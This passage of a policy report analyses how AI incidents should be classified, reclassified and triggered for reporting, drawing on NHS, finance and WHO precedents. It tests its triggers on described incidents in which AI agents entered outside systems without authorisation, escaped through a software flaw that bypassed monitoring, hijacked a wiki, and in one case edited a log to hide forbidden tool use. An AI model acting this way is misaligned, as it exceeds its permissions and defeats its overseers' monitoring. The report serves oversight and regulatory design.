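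In practice, this led to disputes between hospitals and commissioners about whether to keep paying to investigate similar incidents, as NHS Improvement's *The future of NHS patient safety investigation* (2018) describes. People defined words such as "avoidable", "expected" and "unnatural" in different ways to justify their decisions about which incidents to report. Some incidents were labelled "unavoidable" before anyone had carefully compared the patient's care with what it should have been.

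The class had come to be used to measure performance as well as to prompt learning. Hospitals were sometimes reluctant to report problems that involved several organisations, because they feared being held responsible for things outside their control. Staff repeatedly investigated very similar incidents, and some copied recommendations from earlier reports. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, found that a third of the investigation reports it examined contained no clear evidence that the incident had met the criteria.

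NHS England published a replacement, the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, in August 2022. It has no serious-incident class and no threshold for one. The framework explains that resources are finite and that hospitals shouldn't keep responding to incidents because of "subjective thresholds and definitions of harm" when they will learn little. Hospitals now plan their investigations mainly around what they could learn. If a hospital and its local NHS board are satisfied that they are already dealing with a known risk, the hospital can record a new incident involving that risk and talk to the people affected without a separate investigation.

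In *A new approach to patient safety incident response*, Fowler (2022) welcomed the "freedom and discretion" this gives hospitals. Lester Aldridge, a law firm that represents patients in negligence claims and so has an interest in the matter, expects fewer investigations and fewer answers for families. An independent evaluation found widespread support for the framework among 17 early adopters, but this doesn't show that patients are safer.

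The NHS's reasons count against severity triggers in general, including observable ones. A hospital admission is easy to verify, but investigators may learn nothing from the fiftieth admission caused by the same known fault, and they may discover a new danger from a failure that hurts nobody. NHS Improvement also objected to lists of reportable incident types because they drew too much attention away from unlisted incidents. A list of AI triggers could easily have the same effect.

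However, the NHS dropped severity mainly as a trigger for investigation. Hospitals still have a separate legal duty to tell patients about incidents that cause moderate or severe harm or death. They must also investigate any death more likely than not due to problems in care. AI regulators have so far received few reports, so they aren't yet overloaded with repeat incidents.

A drafter could therefore use the severity class to decide who must be told about an AI incident and how quickly, and let the regulator decide separately which incidents to investigate. This should also make downgrades less contentious. English hospitals and commissioners argued about the class partly because it committed them to an expensive investigation. A developer has less reason to dispute a class that only requires a phone call and a short report.

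### What current AI rules allow

None of the main AI rules appears to include a full procedure for changing an incident's class. California's SB 53 has only one class, the critical safety incident, so an event either qualifies or doesn't. A developer that learns more after reporting can file an amended report. But if it decides that an event doesn't qualify, the state's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to overrule it. The Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to report, and a court would then settle the classification, perhaps years later. New York and Illinois seem to have left the same gap.

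A company that follows the federal guidance on control incidents can presumably change its own score whenever it likes.

The EU's AI Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The AI Office can also challenge what a company sends, as Fischer and Presta report it did after the Hugging Face break-in. The Office can demand more information and investigate, but it is less clear who could move an incident into a class with a shorter deadline if the developer disagreed.

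The federal FRONTIER Act would come closest to granting a right to reclassify incidents, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce make a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. But that power covers only the highest class, and the bill hasn't passed.

### Three designs for AI incidents

A legislator who wanted to fill this gap could let developers reclassify their incidents freely, give the decision to an authority, or make it easy to raise a class but require outside consent to lower one. To compare these designs, suppose a developer's agent logs in to a delivery company's server one Sunday. Three versions of the story test different weaknesses:

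- **Early over-report:** the developer reports a serious incident on Monday, and on Thursday the delivery company confirms that it had set up the server for the agent to use.
- **Early under-report:** the developer calls the login a minor configuration error, but the delivery company's logs show that the agent downloaded 3,000 customer records.
- **New evidence:** both companies believe that the agent read nothing, and six months later a forensic examiner working for the delivery company finds that it copied passwords.

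| Design | Early over-report | Early under-report | New evidence after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reclassifies freely | The developer corrects it on Thursday | It stays minor unless the developer raises it | It stays minor unless the developer raises it |
| Authority decides | An official corrects it, perhaps after a wait | An official corrects it if someone supplies the logs | An official corrects it if the authority reopens the case |
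| Easy to raise, consent needed to lower | The regulator agrees to a downgrade once it sees the confirmation | The delivery company raises it by submitting its logs | The delivery company raises it by submitting the findings |

Free reclassification deals best with the over-report. This matters because a developer that expects to be stuck with a bad label will hesitate to report early. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that an incident is serious. Wrongly calling it serious costs *S*, and wrongly calling it minor costs *L*. Calling it serious straight away is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which means

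*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*).

If missing a serious incident and raising a false alarm each cost the developer $5 million, it reports an incident as serious only when it is more than 50% sure. If a quick correction cuts the cost of a false alarm to $1 million, the developer reports when it is more than about 17% sure. These figures are invented, but they show why a scheme meant to encourage early reports needs a fast way to withdraw them.

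The same freedom is useless in the other two cases, because the developer would have to choose to make more trouble for itself. The developer could also downgrade a real incident as easily as a false alarm.

Giving the decision to an authority removes that conflict of interest, but the decision then depends on the authority's staff. The FDA can classify recalls within days because it has committees of specialists and a stock of earlier evaluations. A new AI office with a few engineers might take months, and *S* would grow while the developer waited. The authority also can't raise the classification of an incident it doesn't know about.

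The asymmetric design seems the best of the three, although the NHS's experience shows that it can go wrong. Hospitals and commissioners there argued over words like "avoidable". If the trigger is an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another company's system, the argument is mostly about whether the entry happened and whether anyone had authorised it, which logs and contracts can often settle. It is reasonable to hope that disputes would be shorter as a result, but nobody has tried this for AI.

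The delivery company shouldn't be able to approve a downgrade alone, because the developer could buy its agreement as part of a settlement. A regulator or an independent arbiter like Britain's INES officer would be a better choice. The developer should have to show that the incident never met the trigger, as DORA requires, and the regulator should have a fixed time to answer, such as ten working days. If the regulator misses that deadline, it could publicly mark the incident as "downgrade requested" and pause further reporting duties, rather than approve the request automatically, which would reward developers for overwhelming a small office with requests.

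Raising a class should require less proof than lowering it. A victim, an employee or the regulator could raise it provisionally by producing a record, such as a server log, without proving what caused the event. Some people would misuse this, for example to embarrass a competitor, so the regulator would need the power to reject a record that was obviously fake or irrelevant. A three-year limit like the NRC's would leave plenty of time for the forensic findings in the example.

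The regulator should publish each change with its date, the old and new classes and a short reason, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Developers should be able to appeal against a higher class, but they should have to meet its duties in the meantime, since victims who are told too late can't get the lost time back. In mandatory food recalls, the FDA can similarly order a company to stop distributing a product before any hearing, and cancel or change the order afterwards.

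## Choosing and testing triggers for AI incidents

Victims, developers and regulators can argue productively about an incident's severity class only if they can tell whether the incident met the trigger for that class. A drafter therefore has to choose triggers carefully and test them on incidents whose facts are already known.

### Seven criteria

The injury and breach rules suggest seven criteria for a good trigger. The examples below are mostly invented.

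| Criterion | An event that passes | An event that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake in the grade records it | Paramedics log a call-out to a patient who doubled a dose on a chatbot's advice | The developer's on-call engineer rates an alert as "concerning" |
| It has a date | An agent's first login appears in another company's server log | A user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot |
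| Someone can check it before the report is due | A company confirms by phone that it has cancelled a password an agent stole | A court rules that hiring software broke discrimination law |
| The developer can't easily prevent the record | A registrar records a death | The developer takes its own model offline |
| It tracks real severity | A hospital evacuates a ward after an AI system shuts off the ventilation | A developer emails two million users about a misspelt menu |
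| It needs no finding of fault or full causation | An agent enters a system without its owner's permission | A "negligently designed" agent causes a loss |
| It still works as systems change | Software moves money without anyone's approval | A model above a fixed training size moves money without approval |

The criterion about checking in time rules out triggers that depend on the developer's own report, as well as those that depend on slow courts. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that California's deception trigger depends on facts that an official often couldn't establish without that report. They argue that reporting exists to produce such information, so a law shouldn't require anyone to have it before sending a report.

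People also rarely know the intent behind an incident in the first days, so Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their escalation scheme. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate.

Training size fails the last criterion because it describes the model and not what the model did. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents, and prefer to consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A trigger based on what happened to the victims' machines would apply to such a worm even if the model's training run was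 too small to meet a computing threshold.

### Basis risk

Insurers call the gap between a measured event and the harm it stands for "basis risk". It arises in parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measurement crosses a threshold, whereas ordinary insurance pays for a customer's assessed loss. For example, a hotel could receive $500,000 if the weather station at the nearest airport records a wind speed above 150 kilometres an hour. The insurer can pay within days because nobody has to inspect the damage, and the hotel can't get more by exaggerating it.

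The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the payment won't match the loss. If the airport records 148 kilometres an hour while a stronger gust tears off the hotel's roof, the hotel gets nothing. If the airport records 152 and the hotel loses two parasols, it still gets $500,000. The equivalent errors in an AI severity scheme are a miss, when a serious incident doesn't meet the trigger, and a false alarm, when a minor one does.

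Counts can make an incident look much more severe than it was. In one of Gomez and colleagues' test cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. A trigger based on the number of exposed credentials would put this incident near the top of any scale, but the actual harm reached only level 2 or 3 out of 5. Counts can also make an incident look too mild. Gomez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis, but a count of affected users doesn't reflect that added danger.

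The hotel could reduce its basis risk by using a weather station on its own roof, but then it could tamper with the readings. People drafting triggers for AI incidents face the same trade-off. The most detailed records of what an agent did are usually in the developer's logs, which the developer or even the agent may be able to alter. A trigger based on an event outside the developer's control is harder to tamper with, but that event is usually further from the cause of the incident.

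The hotel could also keep an ordinary insurance policy for losses that the wind gauge misses. Similarly, an AI incident scheme could let a regulator use judgement to raise an incident's class, with written reasons, when the incident is plainly serious but met no trigger. The regulator would need this power less often if the triggers were good, but leaving it out would be risky.

### Nine candidates

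The table scores nine possible triggers against the seven criteria, with 2 for a clear pass, 1 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail. The scores are judgements, and another drafter could reasonably change several of them by a point. The last column covers whether the record would show that an AI system was involved, which is not one of the criteria.

| Candidate trigger | No stake | Dated | In time | Hard to prevent | Tracks severity | No fault needed | Lasting | Total | Shows AI? |
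|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-service call-out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Rarely |
| Third party's notice of unauthorised access | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Sometimes |
| Death or hospital admission, with an AI system named in an official record | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Credentials revoked at another organisation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 | Rarely |
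| Service suspension | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Regulator's order | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Number of people notified | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Sometimes |
| Court filing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Usually |
| Press report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Usually |

The emergency call-out has the highest total but would be a poor trigger by itself, because ambulances go out constantly and a dispatcher has no reason to record that the patient had consulted a chatbot. A call-out becomes useful when combined with evidence that an AI system played a part.

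Service suspension scores badly as a trigger because the developer usually decides whether to suspend. A suspension by a customer, such as a hospital that switches off a supplier's diagnostic software, would score much better. The number of people notified has a similar problem, because the company that sends the notices often decides who needs one.

Regulators' orders and lawsuits usually come months after an incident, so they are more useful for correcting its severity class than for setting it. A regulator's order also tends to require a finding of fault, which a trigger should avoid. Anyone can file a lawsuit, and plaintiffs have a stake in the severity class.

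Press reports arrive sooner but can be wrong about basic facts. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, dates the start of the wiki takeover to May 2023, three years too early, so a reporting deadline counted from that date would have passed before the takeover began.

Revoked credentials helped link OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face, although they seem a weak trigger because companies often change passwords as a precaution. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack, without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found during an internal investigation.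 Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

### How a victim would know that AI was involved

Each company had half of the evidence, and combining it took four days and some luck. Most victims will know less than Hugging Face, which suspected from the start that an AI agent was behind the attack.

A human moderator on the German wiki noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison. Two weeks later, activity rose sharply to about 13,000 edits in a week. If the moderator had known what the posts were and whom to tell, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before most of those edits. The person who hosts the site told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't been in touch even after the story came out.

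Researchers later traced similar activity to other websites (Fortune, 2026), many of them obscure. The sites Satter and Seetharaman list include a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008 and a two-decade-old hobbyist site about text editors, and none of the owners they contacted replied. A scheme that relies on reports from people like these will miss many incidents.

Even specialists can't always identify an agent. The research lab Transluce found failed hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but said it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. In another of Gomez and colleagues' cases, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its software changes, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model it used.

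The developer is usually in a better position to make the match. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to route any network access their agents need through a monitored gateway. A victim would then need to supply only a time and an internet address, and the developer could search the gateway's records for the same connection. A law could require the developer to answer such a query within, say, three days. The search could miss some cases, because an agent that escapes may also bypass the gateway. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

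Developers can't monitor every use of their models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, on their own machine, and the company that trained it can't see how it is used. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to span the whole supply chain. The duty to search for incidents could fall on whoever operates the agent, or on the cloud company whose servers it runs on. If nobody can find the operator, the regulator should still record the incident as unattributed, since several unexplained events with the same pattern may later turn out to have one source.

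Hospitals face a different problem, because the AI system never interacts with the hospital's computers. In the pharmacy example, the doctors could record that the patient had acted on a text message, but they couldn't tell from the text that an AI agent had sent it. If automated health messages had to carry a short reference number, a doctor could copy it into the patient's file and the pharmacy could look it up.

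Hospitals could ask patients whether a chatbot's advice influenced what they did. A doctor should then confirm that the advice plausibly contributed before the admission counts towards a high severity class, because most of the flagged cases could be false. Suppose chatbot advice contributed to 20 of a hospital's 10,000 admissions, and the question identifies 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 16 real cases and about 100 false ones, so only about 14% of the flags would be right.

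First attributions will sometimes be wrong, even when the victim is competent and honest. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face's account changed over two weeks, including a correction on 30 July about which outside organisations had been involved. A severity scheme should accept attributions marked "suspected" and let the parties correct them later.

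### An example scheme

The three-level scheme below is an illustration devised for this report, not an existing or proposed law. It uses the candidate triggers that scored well, and pairs any that rarely show AI involvement with a record that does.

| Level | Trigger | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A death or overnight hospital admission, with an AI system named in the official record; or an agent's unauthorised entry into a system run by a government, a hospital or critical infrastructure, or into ten or more machines at any other organisation | 24 hours |
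| 2 | Any other unauthorised entry by an agent into an outside organisation's system; an emergency call-out, with an AI system named in the record; or at least 100 unauthorised posts, forms, messages or failed break-ins with the same apparent cause within six months | 72 hours |
| 1 | Fewer than 100 such posts, forms, messages or failed break-ins | Quarterly list |

"Unauthorised" means that the organisation running the system hadn't permitted the agent's action. The clock starts when the developer receives notice from anyone or when the event appears in its own logs, whichever comes first.

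In the pharmacy example, the agent's 1,800 texts put the incident in Level 2 even if no doctor connects the patient's admission to an AI system. If staff caught the error after ten minutes, the incident would also start in Level 2, and the pharmacy could then ask for a downgrade.

### Trying it on known events

To count misses and false alarms, we judge whether a victim or a government had good reason to want to know about each event within three days. A miss is an event where the answer is yes but the scheme puts it below Level 2. A false alarm is an event where the answer is no but the scheme puts it at Level 2 or 3. The answers are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recount.

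Besides the incidents described earlier, the test uses several smaller ones. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the failed attempts in Canada, a failed hack of the US Education Department's civil rights office, and unexpected visits by OpenAI's agents to public pages and data of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) says the UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at its own hacking tests, none of which succeeded. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) describes another test, by Irregular, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The last two events in the table are invented, because minor events seldom make the news.

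The right-hand column shows what happens if the threshold for posts, forms, messages and failed break-ins drops from 100 to 10.

| Event | Did someone need to know within three days? | Level with a threshold of 100 | Level with a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Medicare portal | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini at three companies | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Yes | 2 | 2 |
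| Meta's model at one company | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI's model at one website | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| German wiki | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 20 visa applications | Yes | 1 (miss) | 2 |
| OpenAI's agents read 956 of its own secrets | Yes | None (miss) | None (miss) |
| False police tip | No | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempts on the Canadian archive | No | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt on the Education Department | No | 1 | 1 |
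| UK institute's 19 failed actions | No | 1 | 2 (false alarm) |
| Visits to public pages of US agencies | No | None | None |
| Invented: a shopping agent logs in for a customer at a shop that bans agents | No | 2 (false alarm) | 2 (false alarm) |
| Invented: a patient stays overnight with a migraine, and a nurse notes that he asked a chatbot about it | No | 3 (false alarm) | 3 (false alarm) |

With a threshold of 100, the scheme misses two of the nine events that someone needed to know about and raises false alarms for two of the other seven. Lowering the threshold to 10 removes one miss and adds one false alarm. The lower threshold seems better here because a warning after the first visa applications in May might have prevented those in August, while a needless report from the UK institute would have taken a few hours.

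Some of the answers are open to dispute. For example, the Philadelphia police were unhappy that they learned of the false tip late, but Ortutay reports that the website's system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. The test also assumes that Canada and the Education Department each had fewer than ten failed attempts. If either had ten or more, the lower threshold would produce more false alarms.

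The counts also depend on who detects the event. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have recognised an agent's break-in before the developer or tester did. If only a victim's notice could start the clock, the scheme would have caught just one of the nine events in time. The clock can therefore also start from the developer's logs, even though the event happens outside the developer's systems. An outsider can then check the developer's report against the victim's records.

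### Why known cases flatter a scheme

The drafter could easily fix both invented false alarms by excluding logins that the account holder had asked for, and by counting an admission only if a doctor listed the AI system as a possible cause. The scheme with the lower threshold would then have one miss and one false alarm in 16 events. But it would do this well mainly because the drafter had written exceptions for the events in the table. The threshold of 10 has the same weakness, since anyone who knows that a model filed 20 visa applications can choose a number below 20.

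The sample is also small. Even if a scheme caught all nine serious events, its true miss rate could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). With one miss in nine, it could be as high as 43%. To show that the miss rate was below 10%, a scheme would need to catch 29 serious incidents in a row.

The incidents aren't independent, although these calculations assume they are. The Gemini, Anthropic and Meta cases and the OpenAI website case all came from tests run by Irregular, and at least some resulted from the same configuration error. Counting the four as one leaves six serious incidents, so two misses would be a third of the total instead of 22%. The sample also excludes incidents that are still hidden, and triggers probably perform worst on those.

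### Testing on new cases

Drafting a scheme on older cases and testing it on newer ones is a simple way to get a fairer result. Suppose someone had drafted a scheme at the end of August 2026. The serious incidents known by then were the Hugging Face break-in, the Anthropic and Meta cases, the OpenAI website case and the agents' access to OpenAI's own secrets. Four of the five involved an agent entering an outside organisation's system, so the drafter might well have chosen unauthorised entry as the only trigger, with a miss rate of 20% on those five cases.

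The next four serious incidents to become public were the wiki, the Gemini break-ins, the Medicare break-in and the visa applications. The trigger would have caught the Gemini and Medicare break-ins but missed the wiki and the visa applications, a miss rate of 50%. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the two misses show that the drafter overlooked the trouble an agent can cause through a website that is open to everybody.

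A regulator could do this more formally by freezing the wording of a scheme on a set date and testing it on incidents from the following six months. People who didn't draft the scheme should grade the incidents, and they should receive the facts in the order they emerged. A scheme that reaches the right class only after the final investigation isn't much use for a 72-hour report. Gomez and colleagues did something similar when they asked what evidence would have been available at different times, then varied the details of each incident to see when the outcome changed. They acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements, so a regulator should have at least two people grade each case and publish how often they disagree.

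If the drafter changes the wording after seeing the results, those incidents have become drafting cases and the new version needs fresh ones.

Triggers need a separate test for false alarms, because collections of known incidents contain few harmless events. Before the law takes effect, developers could apply a proposed trigger to a month of ordinary agent activity and count how often it fires. Ortutay reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A detector that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms alongside the three real cases.

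### False complaints

If a victim's notice can start a clock, people will sometimes send false notices. A competitor, or an investor who had bet against the developer's shares, could allege a break-in the week before a product launch. Someone could also stage a real entry by leaving a working password in public, waiting for an agent to use it, and then asking for money to keep quiet. This might well work, since Gemini got into two of the three companies with passwords and credentials it had found in a public repository, according to Ortutay.

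A notice should therefore oblige the developer to search its records, but the incident's severity class should change only if somebody finds a match or the developer fails to answer. An invented server log won't match the gateway's records. The regulator would need the power to inspect those records itself, because otherwise a developer could deny a true complaint as easily as a false one. An internet provider or cloud company may hold a third copy of the connection data that neither the developer nor the complainant controls.

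A staged entry is harder to deal with because the agent did enter without permission. Security researchers set such traps to learn how attackers behave, and a trap that catches an agent reveals something useful about it. The regulator could record the event in Level 1 and refuse to compensate the person who set the trap.

Penalties for knowingly false complaints would deter some abuse without shutting out people who lack strong evidence. A company like Hugging Face can produce a technical reconstruction, but the owner of a hobby wiki may only be able to say that 400 strange posts appeared on Tuesday, so strong evidence should not be required of everyone who complains.

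### Too many reports

Suppose a regulator has four analysts who can each spend 30 hours a week on reports, and a proper review takes three hours. They can review 40 reports a week. If 400 arrive, each gets 18 minutes, and the analysts could easily overlook the one that matters. Reporting also takes developers' time, since engineers who are writing reports aren't fixing the fault.

To reduce this burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law could require short reports for a wide range of events and detailed disclosures for a narrower group of events. When a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports and file them periodically, which is roughly how Level 1 works in the example scheme.

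They add that some kinds of event will become less important to report once people understand them well, so regulators need the power to revise the list. A regulator might, for example, reconsider any trigger after 200 consecutive reports lead to no action. Even then, up to about 1.5% of future reports of that kind could matter (3 ÷ 200, a standard approximation at 95% confidence), so it would be safer to move the trigger to the quarterly list than to delete it.

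## Covering incidents that leave no outside trace

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 of the company's stored secrets. The example scheme in the previous section assigned this event no severity level. Nobody outside OpenAI had a record of it, so no external trigger could have detected it.

Some of the most serious incidents leave no outside trace, including theft of a model's weights, deception of the developer, failures during internal use and near misses. For example, a company that uses a model only for its own research has no customers who could complain.

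Waiting for an external trigger to catch any resulting harm works badly for stolen weights, because nobody can recall a copy. It is reasonable for faults that a developer can fix afterwards, if those faults matter only because they might lead to harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, for example if the model tries to corrupt the training of its successor.

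A law could add internal events to its list of triggers, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the law would also need a way to verify the developer's account of those events.

### Testing a scheme on ten incidents

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues is the most direct evidence about the incidents that severity schemes miss. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI law and fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight, which an assessor applies in order.

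| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of case, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones within a set period? |
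| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 out of 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

A "yes" to the third question escalates the incident at once, even if nobody has been hurt. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally, a higher bar than a report to a national regulator. "Alert" means they should share information or offer support.

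| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
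| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software volunteer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
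| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI didn't cause the shooting |

The scheme worked best on severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI system. Rules about internal events could miss cases like the school shooting. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, so the company may have held the only early record. But the case failed the scheme's first test because the AI, though it may have detected warning signs, did not cause the shooting. A legislator who wants companies to warn the police in such cases probably needs to create a separate duty.

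Gomez and colleagues attribute missed incidents to four patterns in how current rules are designed:

- triggers that wait for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier
- separate assessment of each incident, which misses harm that accumulates
- legal thresholds that nobody can test against a developer's data, such as a breach of fundamental rights
- rules built around single events, which don't fit continuous harm.

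They also argue that better triggers alone won't fix this. A trigger can't work if nobody has defined the harm or nobody holds the data.

Their account of California's SB 53 is mostly right, but it differs from the statute in two places. They quote the theft trigger as requiring "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but property damage counts only in the whistleblower provisions, so the reporting duty covers slightly less than they suggest. They also criticise the law's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion for leaving out moderate harm, but those thresholds matter only for the mass-harm and deception triggers. A single injury is enough for theft or loss of control. Their example, a breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 users, would probably still fall outside the law, because psychological harm is unlikely to count as bodily injury.

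The test has serious limits. The same team designed the scheme, chose the incidents and decided the outcomes, and ten hand-picked cases can't give a miss rate. The deepfake and psychological harm cases also depended on more judgement than the table indicates, because the scale has no rule for adding up several level 3 scores and the assessors had to decide that the combined harm was severe. Since all ten cases were already public, the test can't show how a scheme would handle an incident that only the developer knows about.

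### Reporting the danger before the harm

Gomez and colleagues model their immediate escalation criterion on the World Health Organization's rules for events that are dangerous before they do much damage. As they describe those rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of flu that spreads between people.

They think a pre-harm trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm that follows. The table gives judgements on whether four internal events meet these conditions.

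| Event | Little time? | Severe, irreversible harm likely? | Nobody sees both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights of a highly capable model | Yes | Plausibly | Yes |
| A model gives a user detailed help with a biological weapon | Yes | Depends on the user | Yes |
| An agent takes administrator rights over its developer's systems | Yes | Depends what it does next | No, the developer may see both |
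| A model edits a log to hide its use of a forbidden tool | Usually not | Usually not | No, the developer may see both |

Theft of weights has the strongest case for immediate reporting. The edited log probably belongs in a class with a longer deadline, although regulators should still hear about it because repeated deception could be an early sign of something worse. The third event only partly meets the conditions, but including it would have covered the incident in which agents got into OpenAI's stored secrets.

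The comparison with disease is imperfect because doctors in many countries can have a sample tested for smallpox, while no laboratory test can identify "loss of control" and often only the developer can look for it. Specific wording such as "an agent obtained administrator rights that nobody had given it" is less open to dispute than "the developer lost control", and an inspector can check it against the list of permissions. The drafter would have to exclude practice machines that engineers set up for agents to break into.

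The WHO's list is also short. For most other outbreaks, countries answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and report it if at least two answers are "yes". An AI law could likewise combine a few automatic triggers with a judgement test for everything else.

### Grouping small events

Some internal events look trivial until someone considers them together. Gomez and colleagues describe a deepfake case in which Grok users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but the researchers rate the whole pattern 4 or 5.

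DORA already requires banks to combine related outages, and a similar rule could cover a developer's internal alerts. An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission about a month before the 27 June alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. If a rule had required a report within 72 hours of the second such event in 90 days, OpenAI's report would have been due on 30 June, 16 days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

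This example benefits from hindsight. If a large developer sees agents go online without permission every week, a threshold of two would produce constant reports. A regulator would need a few months of counts from several developers to choose a sensible threshold. It should also group events by what the agent did, such as reaching the internet from a closed test, not by the cause the developer gives.

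Grouping incidents across companies is harder. If the same trick gets dangerous advice out of four companies' chatbots, each company may see only one small incident, so somebody has to collect all four reports. Even shared data from developers isn't always enough. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI companies' records alone wouldn't have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered.

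### Setting a limit on a rate

Grouping still only works if there are separate incidents to count. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for continuing low-level harm across many people, with no clear start or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Counting this as an incident would keep the trigger on indefinitely, which would give a regulator no information, but leaving it out would mean the regulator never hears about it.

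One proposal is to borrow from finance, where companies compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses go too far above it. For AI, a report would be due when the rate of some harm changes abnormally.

Suppose a chatbot has 200 million weekly users, and its developer's software flags a baseline of 0.050% of them, or 100,000 people, for conversations that suggest they are losing touch with reality. The developer must report any week above 0.060%, or four weeks in a row above 0.055%. It then releases an update that makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

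| Week after the update | Users flagged | Rate | Weeks in a row above 0.055% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104,000 | 0.052% | 0 |
| 2 | 112,000 | 0.056% | 1 |
| 3 | 114,000 | 0.057% | 2 |
| 4 | 112,000 | 0.056% | 3 |
| 5 | 116,000 | 0.058% | 4 (report due) |

The rate never reaches the one-week limit, but the developer has to report in the fifth week. Nobody has to prove that the chatbot harmed a particular user. The regulator can then ask what changed five weeks earlier.

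The limits must suit the number of users. With 200,000 users, the same baseline would be 100 people, and chance alone would push the count above 120 about once a year. With 200 million users, random variation is proportionally tiny, so a 20% jump would almost certainly have some other cause, though it might be a harmless one, such as an advertising campaign that attracted a different group of users.

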